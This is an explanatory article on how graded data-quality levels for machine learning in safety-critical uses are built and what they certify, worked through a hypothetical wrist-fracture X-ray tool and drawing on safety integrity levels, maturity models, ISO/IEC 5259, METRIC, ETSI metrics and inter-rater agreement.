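# Graded levels for machine-learning data quality in safety-critical systems: how the scales are built and what they certify

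## What is a data level, and why grade data at all?

A data level is a rating of the data behind a machine-learning system, or of the care taken in collecting and checking them. Such scales appear in safety guidelines, in international standards and on labels for health data. A developer can use one to decide how much work a dataset needs before anyone relies on it, while a regulator or a hospital is more likely to see one as a claim about a product. The idea is older than machine learning. Safety engineers have long used numbered levels to state how reliable a protective function must be, and software managers have used them to rate how well an organisation controls its work. Data levels borrow from both traditions, and readers cannot tell from the number alone which tradition a given level follows.

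### How examples become behaviour

In machine learning, developers collect examples, usually with the right answer attached to each, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those answers, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. They normally split the examples into three sets. Training data are the examples that the procedure fits the model to. Validation data let developers compare versions of the model and choose settings, such as how strong a sign of fracture must be before the software raises an alarm. (Safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that a finished system does what its users need, which causes some confusion.) Developers hold back test data until the end, then use them to estimate how often the finished model will err on new cases. This estimate is unreliable if examples leak from one set to another, since a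 model can do well on familiar images by memorising them.

A hypothetical tool flags wrist fractures on X-rays. Its maker trains it on 40,000 images from two large hospitals, nearly all of adults, each labelled "fracture" or "no fracture" by a radiologist. Doctors and nurses in emergency departments, many of whom are not specialists in reading X-rays, look at the image and whatever the tool has marked, then decide whether the patient needs a cast. A radiologist reads the same image later, perhaps the next day. The most serious error is a missed fracture. If the tool marks nothing and the doctor or nurse, partly for that reason, sees nothing, the patient goes home untreated, and a displaced bone may start to heal in the wrong position before anyone notices. A false alarm does less harm, typically an unnecessary splint and a second appointment.

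Now suppose a department uses the tool on children, whose wrists still have growth plates that can look like breaks. In a conventional program, a reviewer could in principle search the code for a rule about children and find that nobody wrote one. The fracture tool has no such rule. Its output on a child's wrist depends on the adult wrists in its training data, so the lack of children's images is a design flaw, just as a missing rule would be.

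Engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies have made the same point about certification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) compares the data in machine learning with the binary code of a classical system. Aviation already has strict rules for data such as airport maps, but the logic that uses those maps is in code, which engineers can partly check without looking at the data. Completeness also has an exact definition for a map, which must include every runway and taxiway in the country. By contrast, nobody can list every wrist X-ray that might arrive. Picard and colleagues conclude that a statistical criterion has to replace strict completeness, and that in some cases the examples are the only specification a system has. They acknowledge that the comparison with code is loose. The same data with different training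 settings give different models, so good data do not guarantee a good tool.

Testing may not expose the gap. If the maker draws its test images from the same two hospitals, the test set lacks children too, and the tool can score well on it. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation as a guide to real-world performance. Part of their evidence is that well-known image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same procedure as the originals. They allow an exception in a case close to that of the fracture tool. Someone who collects every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year can treat the collection as a random sample of that hospital's images only, provided that the images change little from year to year. Their general conclusion seems too strong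 for a hospital that tests a narrow tool on its own patients, but it is harder to dismiss for a product on general sale.

### Quality for a stated use

ISO/IEC 5259, the international standard on data quality for machine learning, defines data quality relative to the intended use. According to the definition quoted in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026), data quality is a characteristic indicating that the data "fulfill the organization's data requirements for a specific context". The same 40,000 wrist images may meet that definition for a clinic that treats adults and fail it for a children's hospital. A level therefore means little without a stated use, and somebody has to write down the requirements before anybody can grade data against them.

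Reis and colleagues hold that people can measure only particular characteristics of a dataset, such as balance or diversity, and not its quality as such. They write a metric as a function, Q: (D, P) → ℝ, which takes a dataset D and a characteristic P and returns a real number. To turn these numbers into a level, someone must decide which numbers are good enough and how to combine them.

DO-200B, aviation's standard for processing aeronautical data, instead defines quality as the "degree or level of confidence" that data meet the user's requirements. The difference matters for grading because an excellent dataset that nobody has evidence for has high quality under the ISO/IEC definition but not under DO-200B's.

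### Levels that set a demand

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns or railway signalling work with safety integrity levels, or SILs. A SIL is a class of reliability that a safety function must reach, and engineers choose the class according to the risk. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, traces the idea to two changes: engineers began to treat safety as a scale of risk instead of a yes-or-no property, and they began to put software into safety systems. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can estimate from past records. Software does not wear out, and its faults are systematic, which means they come from mistakes in the specification or design and remain until somebody removes them. The absence of children from the wrist data is also a systematic fault.

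IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electrical and programmable control systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how likely a function is to fail dangerously, with one set of bands for functions that operate continuously and another for functions that act only on demand, at most about once a year.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Equivalent to one failure in roughly | Probability of failure on demand |
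|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

To find the SIL, engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk that the equipment poses without protection, decide what risk is tolerable and assign the required reduction to a safety function. Suppose a machine without protection would injure someone about once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate one injury in 5,000 years. The protective function may then fail on at most 1 demand in 500, or 2 × 10⁻³, which lies in the SIL 2 band. The SIL determines how rigorous the development must be. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a guide for particle accelerators, explains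 that uniform requirements are too conservative for some applications, and that assessing the risk of each one avoids both over-design and under-design.

The case for grading data is much the same. Hiring a second radiologist to check every label costs money, and so does collecting images from ten more hospitals. The maker of the fracture tool probably needs checks like these, but the maker of an app that sorts holiday photographs doesn't. A single pass mark for both would either waste money on the app or be too lax for the fracture tool.

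It is debatable whether the fracture tool needs a SIL. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that an assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it, and here the doctor makes the final decision. That reasoning seems insufficient for this product because the doctor can only overrule marks the tool has made, and a missed fracture has no mark.

The SIL bands would also be very hard for such a tool to meet. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the best classifiers have an error rate of about 1% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, even with five guesses per image. A fracture tool with that error rate, reading ten images an hour, would make one error every ten hours, or 10⁻¹ per hour. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times lower. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because many errors are false alarms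 and the radiologist's later reading catches some of the rest, but these are unlikely to account for a ten-thousandfold difference.

### Levels that rate control

The Capability Maturity Model began with a different problem, software projects that ran late and cost twice their budget. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to judge its contractors. In SEI's *Capability Maturity Model* (1993), a process is mature to the extent that it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective", and an organisation stands on one of five levels:

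- Level 1, Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
- Level 2, Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
- Level 3, Defined: the organisation has documented a standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
- Level 4, Managed: staff collect detailed measurements of the process and the product, and use them to keep both under control.
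- Level 5, Optimizing: staff use those measurements, and trials of new ideas, to keep improving the process.

The scale is ordinal. Level 4 ranks above level 2, but nothing in the model makes it twice as good.

Health care has borrowed the model. *Improving Digital Hospital Transformation* (Williams, Lovelock and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a version for data back-ups in primary care. At level 3, staff start a full, encrypted back-up by hand every day and check its reliability from time to time. At level 5, back-ups run continuously and staff track the outcome of each one. The levels don't depend on what the files contain, so a clinic could reach level 5 even if its X-rays were mislabelled.

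SEI made a related distinction between a process's capability, the range of results people can expect from it, and its performance, the results a project actually gets. Undisciplined organisations sometimes produce excellent software through the heroic efforts of a dedicated team. Presumably a team at level 1 can produce an excellent dataset in the same way, but nobody would have a reason to expect its next dataset to be as good. The model is still used under the name CMMI. ISACA, the professional association that now runs it, has added practices for data management and also offers a maturity model for AI.

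### What "level 3" can mean

A data level can rate how strict the data requirements must be given the risk, the rigour of the process behind the data, or a measured property of the dataset. If the maker of the fracture tool advertises "level 3 data", the label could mean any of these. The tool and the thresholds in the last row below are invented.

| What the level rates | Meaning of "level 3" for the fracture tool | What it leaves open |
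|---|---|---|
| The demand made by the risk | A missed fracture can do serious harm, so the data must meet strict requirements | Whether the data meet them, or even exist yet |
| The rigour of the process | The maker has a documented procedure for collecting and labelling images, and all its projects follow it | Whether the images include any children |
| A measured property of the dataset | A second radiologist agreed with at least 95% of a sample of labels, and every listed type of fracture has at least 200 images | Whether those thresholds are high enough for the harm |

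The level demanded is the required level, and the level an assessor finds, in the process or in the data, is the achieved level. A hospital that buys the tool needs to know both, and whether the assessor examined the process or the data. A level can also rate how rigorously something was checked rather than how rigorously it was made. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) points to the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of products. The scheme's seven assurance levels rate how rigorously a laboratory evaluated a product, independently of the security functions its maker claims.

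SILs are an example of how easily people confuse these meanings. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, observed that engineers use the same label for the required behaviour of a safety function and for the set of software methods that goes with it, although no technical basis links the methods to the failure rate. He described a 200,000-line program whose developers had followed a SIL 1-compliant process and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in discoveries, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. He then applied a bound from reliability theory. If N faults remain, and developers test for T hours under steady conditions and fix each fault when it first appears, the failure rate afterwards is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With two faults and 1,060 hours of testing, the maximum rate is one dangerous failure per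 1,440 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the bound was probably pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. Safeguards outside the software meant that the system still met its safety requirements. This is only one project, but its process clearly met the requirements for its level while the best available estimate put the product's failure rate well above the rate for that level.

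Redmill had similarly concluded that a SIL is a target that sets the rigour of the work, and that following the prescribed methods does not prove that the target has been met. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508's first part, acknowledges that engineers generally cannot quantify systematic failures, but still allows them to claim the target failure rate once they have met all the requirements. This seems to support Redmill, because the claim then rests on the drafting committee's experience and judgement rather than on measurement of the system.

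The new edition separates the required SIL more clearly from the "systematic capability" that a system achieves. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2025 draft also sorts AI software into three classes, ranging roughly from software that existing safety methods can handle to software they cannot. The draft applies in full to class I and, with extra requirements from a companion document, to class II. For class III, it applies the SIL concept only to the hardware that runs the software.

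## What separates adequate data from inadequate data?

To determine what level a dataset has achieved, an assessor has to decide which of its properties matter and how much of each is enough. Researchers and standards committees have published many lists of these properties, usually called "dimensions". The lists are fairly consistent about what can go wrong with data, but they contain much less guidance on how much of each property is enough. Most disputes about a real dataset are likely to be about that second question.

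### The main lists

The best-known early list of data quality dimensions dates from 1996, when Wang and Strong surveyed data users and sorted their answers into 15 dimensions. Other authors have since proposed more than 200 dimensions, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026).

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021) give a much shorter list in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to gather evidence that a machine-learning component is safe. They name four "desiderata" for data:

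- Relevant: the data match the setting in which the system will work. X-rays of ankles are not relevant to a wrist tool.
- Complete: the examples cover the whole range of situations that the system may meet, including combinations of features.
- Balanced: the classes, and other features that matter, occur in suitable proportions.
- Accurate: the measurements and labels reflect the real world.

METRIC, a framework for medical training data, came out of a systematic review. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) found 5,408 studies through three databases and the studies' own references, and kept 120. They extracted 461 different terms for aspects of data quality and grouped them by meaning into 15 dimensions, or 38 counting subdimensions. Their preprint, posted six months earlier, was based on a smaller search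 (2,362 studies found, 62 kept) but had the same 15 and 38. This suggests the list is fairly stable, although the same team did the sorting both times and may have fitted the new papers into its old categories.

The current version has 26 dimensions because the group has since merged some and promoted most of the subdimensions. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) describes these changes as mainly organisational. The dimensions fall into five clusters: measurement process (device and human errors, missing values), timeliness, representativeness (whether the data contain the right patients, and enough of them), informativeness and consistency.

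ISO/IEC 5259-2, the measurement part of the international standard, attaches measures to its dimensions. Jung and colleagues list about fifty measures, from the share of missing values to the brightness of images. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published 18 metrics with formulas in May 2026. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* groups them under basic correctness, usability, fairness and privacy.

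The word "complete" has different meanings in these lists. For Ashmore and colleagues, a dataset with no children is incomplete if the tool will encounter children. Wang and Strong also used the word broadly, for the breadth, depth and scope of information. In METRIC, ISO/IEC 5259-2 and ETSI's metrics, completeness concerns empty fields, so the same dataset can score 100% if every field is filled.

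| List | Size | Term for empty fields | Term for missing kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | 4 desiderata | none of its own | complete |
| METRIC, current version | 26 dimensions | completeness | variety |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | about 50 measures | completeness | representativeness, diversity |
| ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) | 18 metrics | completeness | coverage |

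"Coverage" is the clearer word for whether the data contain enough cases of every situation that the system must handle.

### From a dimension to a criterion

No dataset can pass or fail "variety". Someone first has to turn the dimension into a criterion, which takes four steps. For a version of the fracture tool that works on children, they might go like this:

1. State the use. The tool will mark possible fractures on wrist X-rays of patients aged 2 to 15 in emergency departments.
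2. Derive a data requirement. Growth plates change as children grow, so the data must include broken and healthy wrists from every part of that age range.
3. Choose a measure. Count the images for each combination of two-year age band and diagnosis, and take the smallest count.
4. Set a threshold. The smallest count must be at least 100.

The figure of 100 is invented, and a better one would be hard to find. Becker and colleagues collected 60 metrics for medical data and acknowledge that none has an established threshold. They doubt that any fixed threshold works for all uses. They propose looking instead for tipping points, the values at which a trained system starts to perform worse. This would require experiments that isolate the effect of one dimension.

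Schwabe and colleagues found that experiments of this kind had concentrated on dimensions that are easy to manipulate, such as the amount of data, missing values and wrong labels, and had mostly measured predictive performance. More data helped, with diminishing returns. The maker of the fracture tool could train on 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per combination and plot the miss rate to see where it levels off. Beyond that point, more images of the same sort would add little, but whether the remaining miss rate is acceptable depends on the harm that missed fractures cause.

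### A measure can leave out the hard part

Step 3 looks easier than step 4, since the standards supply formulas. Jung and colleagues found that many of the formulas cannot be used as they stand. Their main example is syntactic accuracy, which concerns whether a value has a valid form:

syntactic accuracy = (items with syntactically accurate values) ÷ (items that need to be syntactically accurate)

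The standards do not explain how to decide whether a value is accurate. If a field for the side of the body contains "left", "L" and "lft", one assessor may accept all three and another only the first. Both would be following the standards but would report different scores.

To close the gap, Jung and colleagues require anyone who implements a measure to specify four things: the column or table that receives the score, the units U to count, the reference θ that defines what is correct, and a condition φ that gives each unit a value from 0 to 1. The score is then the average over the units:

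X = (1/|U|) · Σ φ_θ(u), summed over every unit u in U

For patients' ages, the units could be the 10,000 entries in the age column, and the reference could be the interval from 0 to 110 years. The condition assigns 1 to an age inside the interval and 0 to any age outside it. An expert can set the reference, or software can learn it from data that somebody has accepted as clean.

This scheme also shows which measures a computer can calculate unaided. Software can count empty fields from the data alone, but it needs a reference to measure accuracy. The standard's representativeness ratio needs expert judgement, and Jung and colleagues consider it impossible to automate. The fracture tool's main weakness is therefore the one that software is least able to find. Automated reports on data quality will also tend to contain a lot about empty fields and little about coverage.

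The team tested its software by deliberately damaging clean data. In a 1,000-row table of hospital data, misspelling half the entries in the text columns lowered syntactic accuracy by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping half the entries for other valid entries from the same column lowered it by only 0.004, so a record with "left" where the patient broke the right wrist would pass. Another measure, which checks whether the values in a row are consistent with each other, fell by 0.89 after the same swaps. One score rose as the data got worse, because it increases with the number of unique values and misspellings create new ones.

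A second test used 745,380 synthetic patient records and a model that predicts falls. As the share of damaged cells in the affected columns rose from zero to half, the model's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who fell above a random patient who did not, dropped from 0.879 to 0.776. Most of the quality scores fell too, which is encouraging. However, Jung and colleagues damaged only the test records and left the training data clean, so the result does not show what a model learns from bad data. They also did not remove any group of patients. Record completeness, the share of rows with no gaps, was zero throughout, even when the model performed best, because every row lacked at least one value.

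They also warn that a reference learned from data has the same gaps as those data. If the maker of the fracture tool used its adult patients as the clean reference, the software would learn an age range that starts at 18 and report a child's age as an error.

### ETSI's trial of its own formulas

ETSI tried its metrics on two public datasets. The first, which contains simulated sensor readings from 100 jet engines, got several perfect scores, including one for accuracy. ETSI calculated accuracy by checking that 192 readings from one temperature sensor all lay within three standard deviations of their own mean. A sensor that read one degree too high throughout would also have passed this check.

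The second dataset describes 32,561 people from a 1994 US census database. Four of the results show how much depends on the choice of measure:

- Completeness was 99.1%, since 4,262 of 455,854 cells were empty.
- Coverage was 100%, because the data included people from all five racial categories in the census. One person in each would have given the same score.
- Label quality was 100%. The team had checked 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, under half a percent of the total, and found that the data correctly listed all of them as high earners.
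- Representation bias was 0.36, where 1 means parity. This is the share of high earners among women (10.9%) divided by the share among men (30.6%).

The last metric compares outcomes and doesn't measure how many women the data include. If a fifth of the adults' X-rays and a fifth of the children's showed a fracture, the fracture data would score a perfect 1, even if they included very few children.

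ETSI concluded that accuracy is often impossible to calculate without an outside source of truth, and that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process but a context-aware discipline". The trial supports both conclusions well, but it gives weaker support to ETSI's other conclusion, that the formulas work effectively on real data, because one dataset was a simulation and some of the perfect scores came from checks that were very easy to pass.

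### Choosing measures for a use

Metric Hub, an online library of measures for medical data, is meant to help users consider context before they calculate anything. Becker and colleagues judged that mostly quantitative methods can assess 14 of METRIC's 26 dimensions, and the library's 60 metrics cover those 14. Each metric has a card with its definition, range, uses and pitfalls. The user first picks the dimensions that matter most for the risk and the intended use, then follows a decision tree for each one. The path through each tree depends on the type of data, what the model will do and what reference information is available.

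For accuracy, the first question in the tree is whether a ground truth exists, meaning a set of answers that people accept as correct. If it does, the user measures agreement with it. If not, the user needs a blank measurement, which can show the smallest amount a device can detect. A user who has neither measures entropy, which is how unpredictable a signal is. Becker and colleagues expect this to be the common outcome for medical data. They defend entropy as a practical substitute but accept that it is not a classical measure of accuracy. A hospital that sees an "accuracy" figure in a data report should ask how the maker calculated it.

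The demonstration used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 18,885 patients. The trees selected 16 measures. The team then calculated them for the full collection and for three subsets that it had deliberately unbalanced:

| Change to the data | Measure | Full collection | Altered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 men and 1,000 women | Hill number for sex | 2.00 | 1.47 |
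| Recordings from a single device | Hill number for device | 5.59 | 1.00 |
| Few healthy patients | Imbalance ratio for diagnoses | 3.59 | 8.77 |

A Hill number expresses variety as the number of equally common groups that would give the same variety. The published values for sex match the formula 1/Σp², where p is each group's share. With 80% men and 20% women, the result is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47.

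Each change affected the measures that were supposed to detect it and left most of the others almost unchanged. The Hill number's formula guarantees this result, so it is hardly a finding. Becker and colleagues leave to future work how much the imbalances would harm a trained model. Some incidental results are more instructive. Patients' ages spanned 298 years because the collection records the oldest patients as 300 to protect their privacy. Only 37% of the background information was present, but the team did not consider this a sign of poor quality because the 26 fields were so varied. The library produced no score for wrong labels because most recordings had only one annotator.

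### Labels when experts disagree

The lack of a score for labels is a serious gap, because a model learns whatever its labels contain. The label completeness measure in ISO/IEC 5259-2 measures only whether labels are present, so a set of 10,000 X-rays labelled by coin toss would score 100%.

Checking whether labels are correct requires a ground truth, and Schwabe and colleagues point out that there usually isn't one in medicine. Expert annotators often disagree considerably, and the same doctor may judge the same image differently on another day. Even well-known datasets of simple images, such as handwritten digits, contain a significant percentage of wrong labels.

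The maker of the fracture tool has to choose what will count as the truth. It could accept one radiologist's reading, take the majority of three, or have the three discuss each image until they agree (consensus reading). It could also wait for later evidence, such as a CT scan or a second X-ray after the bone has begun to heal. These methods will label some images differently. Later evidence is probably the closest to the truth, but doctors mostly order extra scans for patients they are worried about, so the images with the best labels are not a fair sample of all wrists. A majority vote works for every image, but it makes a 2–1 split look the same as a unanimous reading.

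Whichever method the maker chooses, it can measure how far its readers agree. Simple percentages mislead here, because two people who both say "no fracture" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced a correction known as kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that chance would produce if each reader kept the same overall rate of "fracture" labels but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 wrist X-rays:

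| | B: fracture | B: no fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fracture | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| A: no fracture | 70 | 750 | 820 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

They agree on 150 + 750 = 900 images, so p_o = 0.90. By chance, both would say "fracture" for 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.040 of the images and both would say "no fracture" for 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.640, which makes p_e about 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

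In a clinic where fractures are rarer, suppose both radiologists see a fracture on 10 images, each sees one on 25 images where the other does not, and both see nothing on the remaining 940. They agree on 95% of the images, but since p_e is 0.932, kappa is only 0.26. They agree on 10 of the 60 images where at least one of them sees a fracture. A rule that requires 95% agreement between radiologists, like the one in the invented "level 3" label for the fracture tool, would accept this sample.

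A kappa threshold isn't enough either. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. Many researchers still use these bands. Kappa also depends on how common fractures are, so comparing values from hospitals with different patients is risky. Above all, agreement does not establish correctness. Two radiologists who trained in the same department may overlook the same faint fractures and still have a high kappa. If the tool overlooks those fractures too, a test against their labels will count each miss as correct. For a product whose worst error is a missed fracture, it seems worth paying for later evidence on at least a sample of the images labelled "no fracture", including some that nobody doubted.

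### What routine checks find in hospital records

Most hospital data need a lot of work before anyone can ask whether they meet a threshold. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds machine-learning tools for Duke University's hospitals, searched the record system for results of creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, and found 14 different names related to it. A developer who searched for one name could have missed the results filed under the others.

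The institute now runs a standard set of checks, introduced in *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (Sendak, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2022). *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. Staff first group the data elements that measure the same thing and convert them to common units. They then check every element for completeness, plausibility and conformance to the expected format. Finally, clinicians decide whether each element is fit for use or needs another source or further changes. Across five projects with data on 247,536 patients, staff removed or transformed 117 data elements.

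These figures are good evidence that raw hospital records are not ready for machine learning, at least in this health system. They don't measure how many elements were actually wrong, because they combine removals with transformations, which may include routine unit changes. They also aren't evidence that the checks led to better models. The last phase relies on clinicians' judgement, so the institute in effect leaves the question of thresholds to people who know how the data will be used. This is sensible but hard for an outsider to verify.

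Checking data one element at a time is unlikely to reveal that a group of patients is missing. Duke's teams look at groups separately. When they built a model to predict HIV risk, for example, they built another using only women's data, because earlier models had failed to predict new cases among women.

### One dataset, two uses

Suppose that the maker of the fracture tool obtains a new test set of 10,000 wrist X-rays, and that 99% of the records have no empty fields. The set contains 9,800 images of adults from 12 hospitals and 200 images of children, all from one hospital. The maker wants to sell the tool both to a clinic that treats only adults and to a children's hospital. It applies the same criteria to each group (all the numbers are invented):

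| Criterion | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| At least 98% of records have no empty fields | 99%: met | 99%: met |
| Two radiologists read every image, and a third settles disagreements | Yes: met | Yes: met |
| At least 500 images show a fracture | 1,960: met | 40: not met |
| Images come from at least 5 hospitals | 12: met | 1: not met |
| Every age band has at least 50 fractures | Smallest band 140: met | Smallest band 2: not met |

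If the thresholds are reasonable, the set is adequate for testing the tool on adults, but it is inadequate for the children's hospital in two ways. First, 40 fractures are too few to show that the tool rarely misses one, and they average fewer than six in each of the seven two-year age bands.

The other problem is that all the images come from one hospital, and more images from the same place would not solve it. If the tool did badly on these children, nobody could tell whether their age or the hospital's equipment caused it. If it did well, that might be because this hospital takes unusually clear X-rays. The images could still be useful to the hospital that supplied them. Sandhu and colleagues mention cases in which a model of surgical complications was more accurate when trained on a hospital's own data than on data pooled from several hospitals. But a maker that sells to other hospitals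 can't rely on the advantage of local data.

None of this shows in the overall completeness score. Of the 200 children's records, 198 have no empty fields. If the maker deleted all 200, it would have 9,702 complete records out of 9,800, and the score would still be 99%. The score can even hide the kind of gap it is meant to measure. If all 100 incomplete records belonged to children, half the children's records would have empty fields, and the score would still be 99%.

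A Hill number is a better measure. For the two age groups it is 1/(0.98² + 0.02²), or 1.04, which shows that the set consists almost entirely of one group. But 1.04 is acceptable if the tool will be used only on adults, and a set of 200 adults and 200 children would score 2.00, the maximum for two groups, with a small fraction of the data. The maker needs both the Hill number and the count for each group, and must know the intended use to interpret them.

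The safest course is to calculate every measure separately for each group of patients the tool will serve, as in the table. With more groups and criteria, this soon produces dozens of results, and anyone who wants a single level still has to decide how to combine them.

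## How is a graded scale built?

The designers of a scale decide what to rate, which dimensions to include, how to word each level, what level each use requires, what evidence to accept, who does the grading and, finally, how to combine the results. Several of the best-documented recent scales grade whole systems, security measures or governance instead of datasets. But their designers faced the same choices and published enough detail to show how some of those choices affected the grades.

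### What to rate, and on which dimensions

The Capability Maturity Model rates a whole organisation. Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, describe a five-level scale that the travel site Booking.com applies to each machine-learning system separately, because one company usually owns systems of very different maturity. They decided against grading individual models, since one model may serve several applications and one application may combine several models. AgentStripes, a scale by Naik and colleagues for AI agents (programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks), grades only one released version at a time, and the grade lapses when the developer releases another.

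A data level needs the same precision. If the maker of the fracture tool adds 5,000 images from a third hospital, or removes a batch with bad labels, the old level describes a dataset that the tool no longer uses.

The broader the object being graded, the less its grade reveals about data. Booking.com's scale has 25 requirements, including ones on running costs and code readability. Only a handful concern data, such as the requirements to validate the system's input and filter out records created by bots. None concerns labels, so a system could reach the top level even if nobody had checked its training labels for errors.

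The dimensions depend on what the designers are worried about. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) is meant to protect organisations from attacks on their models, such as someone adding corrupted examples to the training data. Seven of its factors concern data: the origin and integrity of the training data, labelling, data flow, storage, governance, quality reviews and the use of data from public sources. The list omits coverage, presumably because attackers rarely cause gaps such as a missing group of patients.

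### How to word the levels

Breier and colleagues describe three steps for each factor. For the two most relevant to data quality, the steps amount to this (integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission):

| Factor | No guarantees | Partial guarantees | High guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Origin unclear; nobody can check integrity | Origin known; integrity can be checked to some extent | Origin known; complete inventory; guaranteed integrity |
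| Labels | A third party labelled the data and nobody checked the labels | A trustworthy third party labelled the data, but nobody checked the labels | Somebody checked all the labels |

The first row works well enough for security. But the fracture tool's 40,000 images could earn "high guarantees" even though they show mostly adult wrists, as long as the maker recorded the source of every image and secured the files.

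The second row doesn't cover every case. If the maker's own staff labelled the images and nobody checked them, neither of the lower steps fits, because both refer to a third party. If a second radiologist checked a tenth of the labels, the dataset falls between "partial" and "high". Breier and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the assessor enter any score from 0 to 1, with the three descriptions as a guide. But the assessor then has to come up with the number, and two assessors may well score the same dataset differently.

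Castelli and colleagues leave less room for invention. Many of their requirements have a minimal and a full version, often with a number or a yes-or-no test. The levels are cumulative, which means that a system at level 4 also meets everything required at levels 1 to 3. Four of the requirements show the pattern:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
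| A team owns the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the code that automated tests cover | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Automation of the pipeline that rebuilds the model | – | – | Partial | Full | Full |
| Experiment that shows a benefit | – | – | One | One | Repeated after six months |

Cumulative levels are easy to read, since one number stands for a known set of achievements, but they also force everyone to improve in the same order. Naik and colleagues thought that AI agents differ too much for one sequence to suit them all, so they fixed the order only for safeguards whose absence other strengths can't offset, and let developers work on everything else in any order. A similar approach would probably suit data. The maker of the fracture tool needs to know where its images came from before anyone can judge much else, but the order in which it then rechecks the labels and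 finds more hospitals matters little.

Precise thresholds make a level easier to check, but they can still be wrong. Staff at Booking.com complained that several were arbitrary and too strict, including the one for automated tests. Castelli and colleagues replied that they had taken the thresholds from industry standards or from the distribution of results among the company's systems. That distribution shows what is usual at Booking.com, which may be more or less than a system needs. The thresholds also don't seem entirely settled, since the published requirements set full test coverage at 80% of the code, while a sample report from the company's software recommends 50%.

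### How to set the required level

Booking.com sets the required level according to how much a system matters to the business. An experimental system needs level 1, a production system with moderate impact needs level 3, and a critical one needs level 5. Levels 2 and 4 are never required and exist only to show progress. A production system is critical if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It receives more requests than 66% of the company's production systems.
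- More than four teams or products depend on it.
- It generates more than 1% of yearly revenue.
- It is of strategic importance.

None of these conditions concerns harm to people. Suppose a hospital built the fracture tool for its own emergency department. The tool would earn no revenue, two departments would depend on it, and its ten images an hour would be very little traffic compared with the hospital's booking software. Unless a manager declared it strategically important, it would count as non-critical and need only level 3. The first condition is also relative, so about a third of a company's production systems will always count as critical, even if none of them could hurt anyone.

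This is acceptable in a scale for a travel site. Castelli and colleagues believe their default levels will suit most large organisations that have no safety-critical applications, and suggest that organisations with such applications might choose stricter standards. It would be a mistake to use the five levels for a medical product and keep the business rules that come with them.

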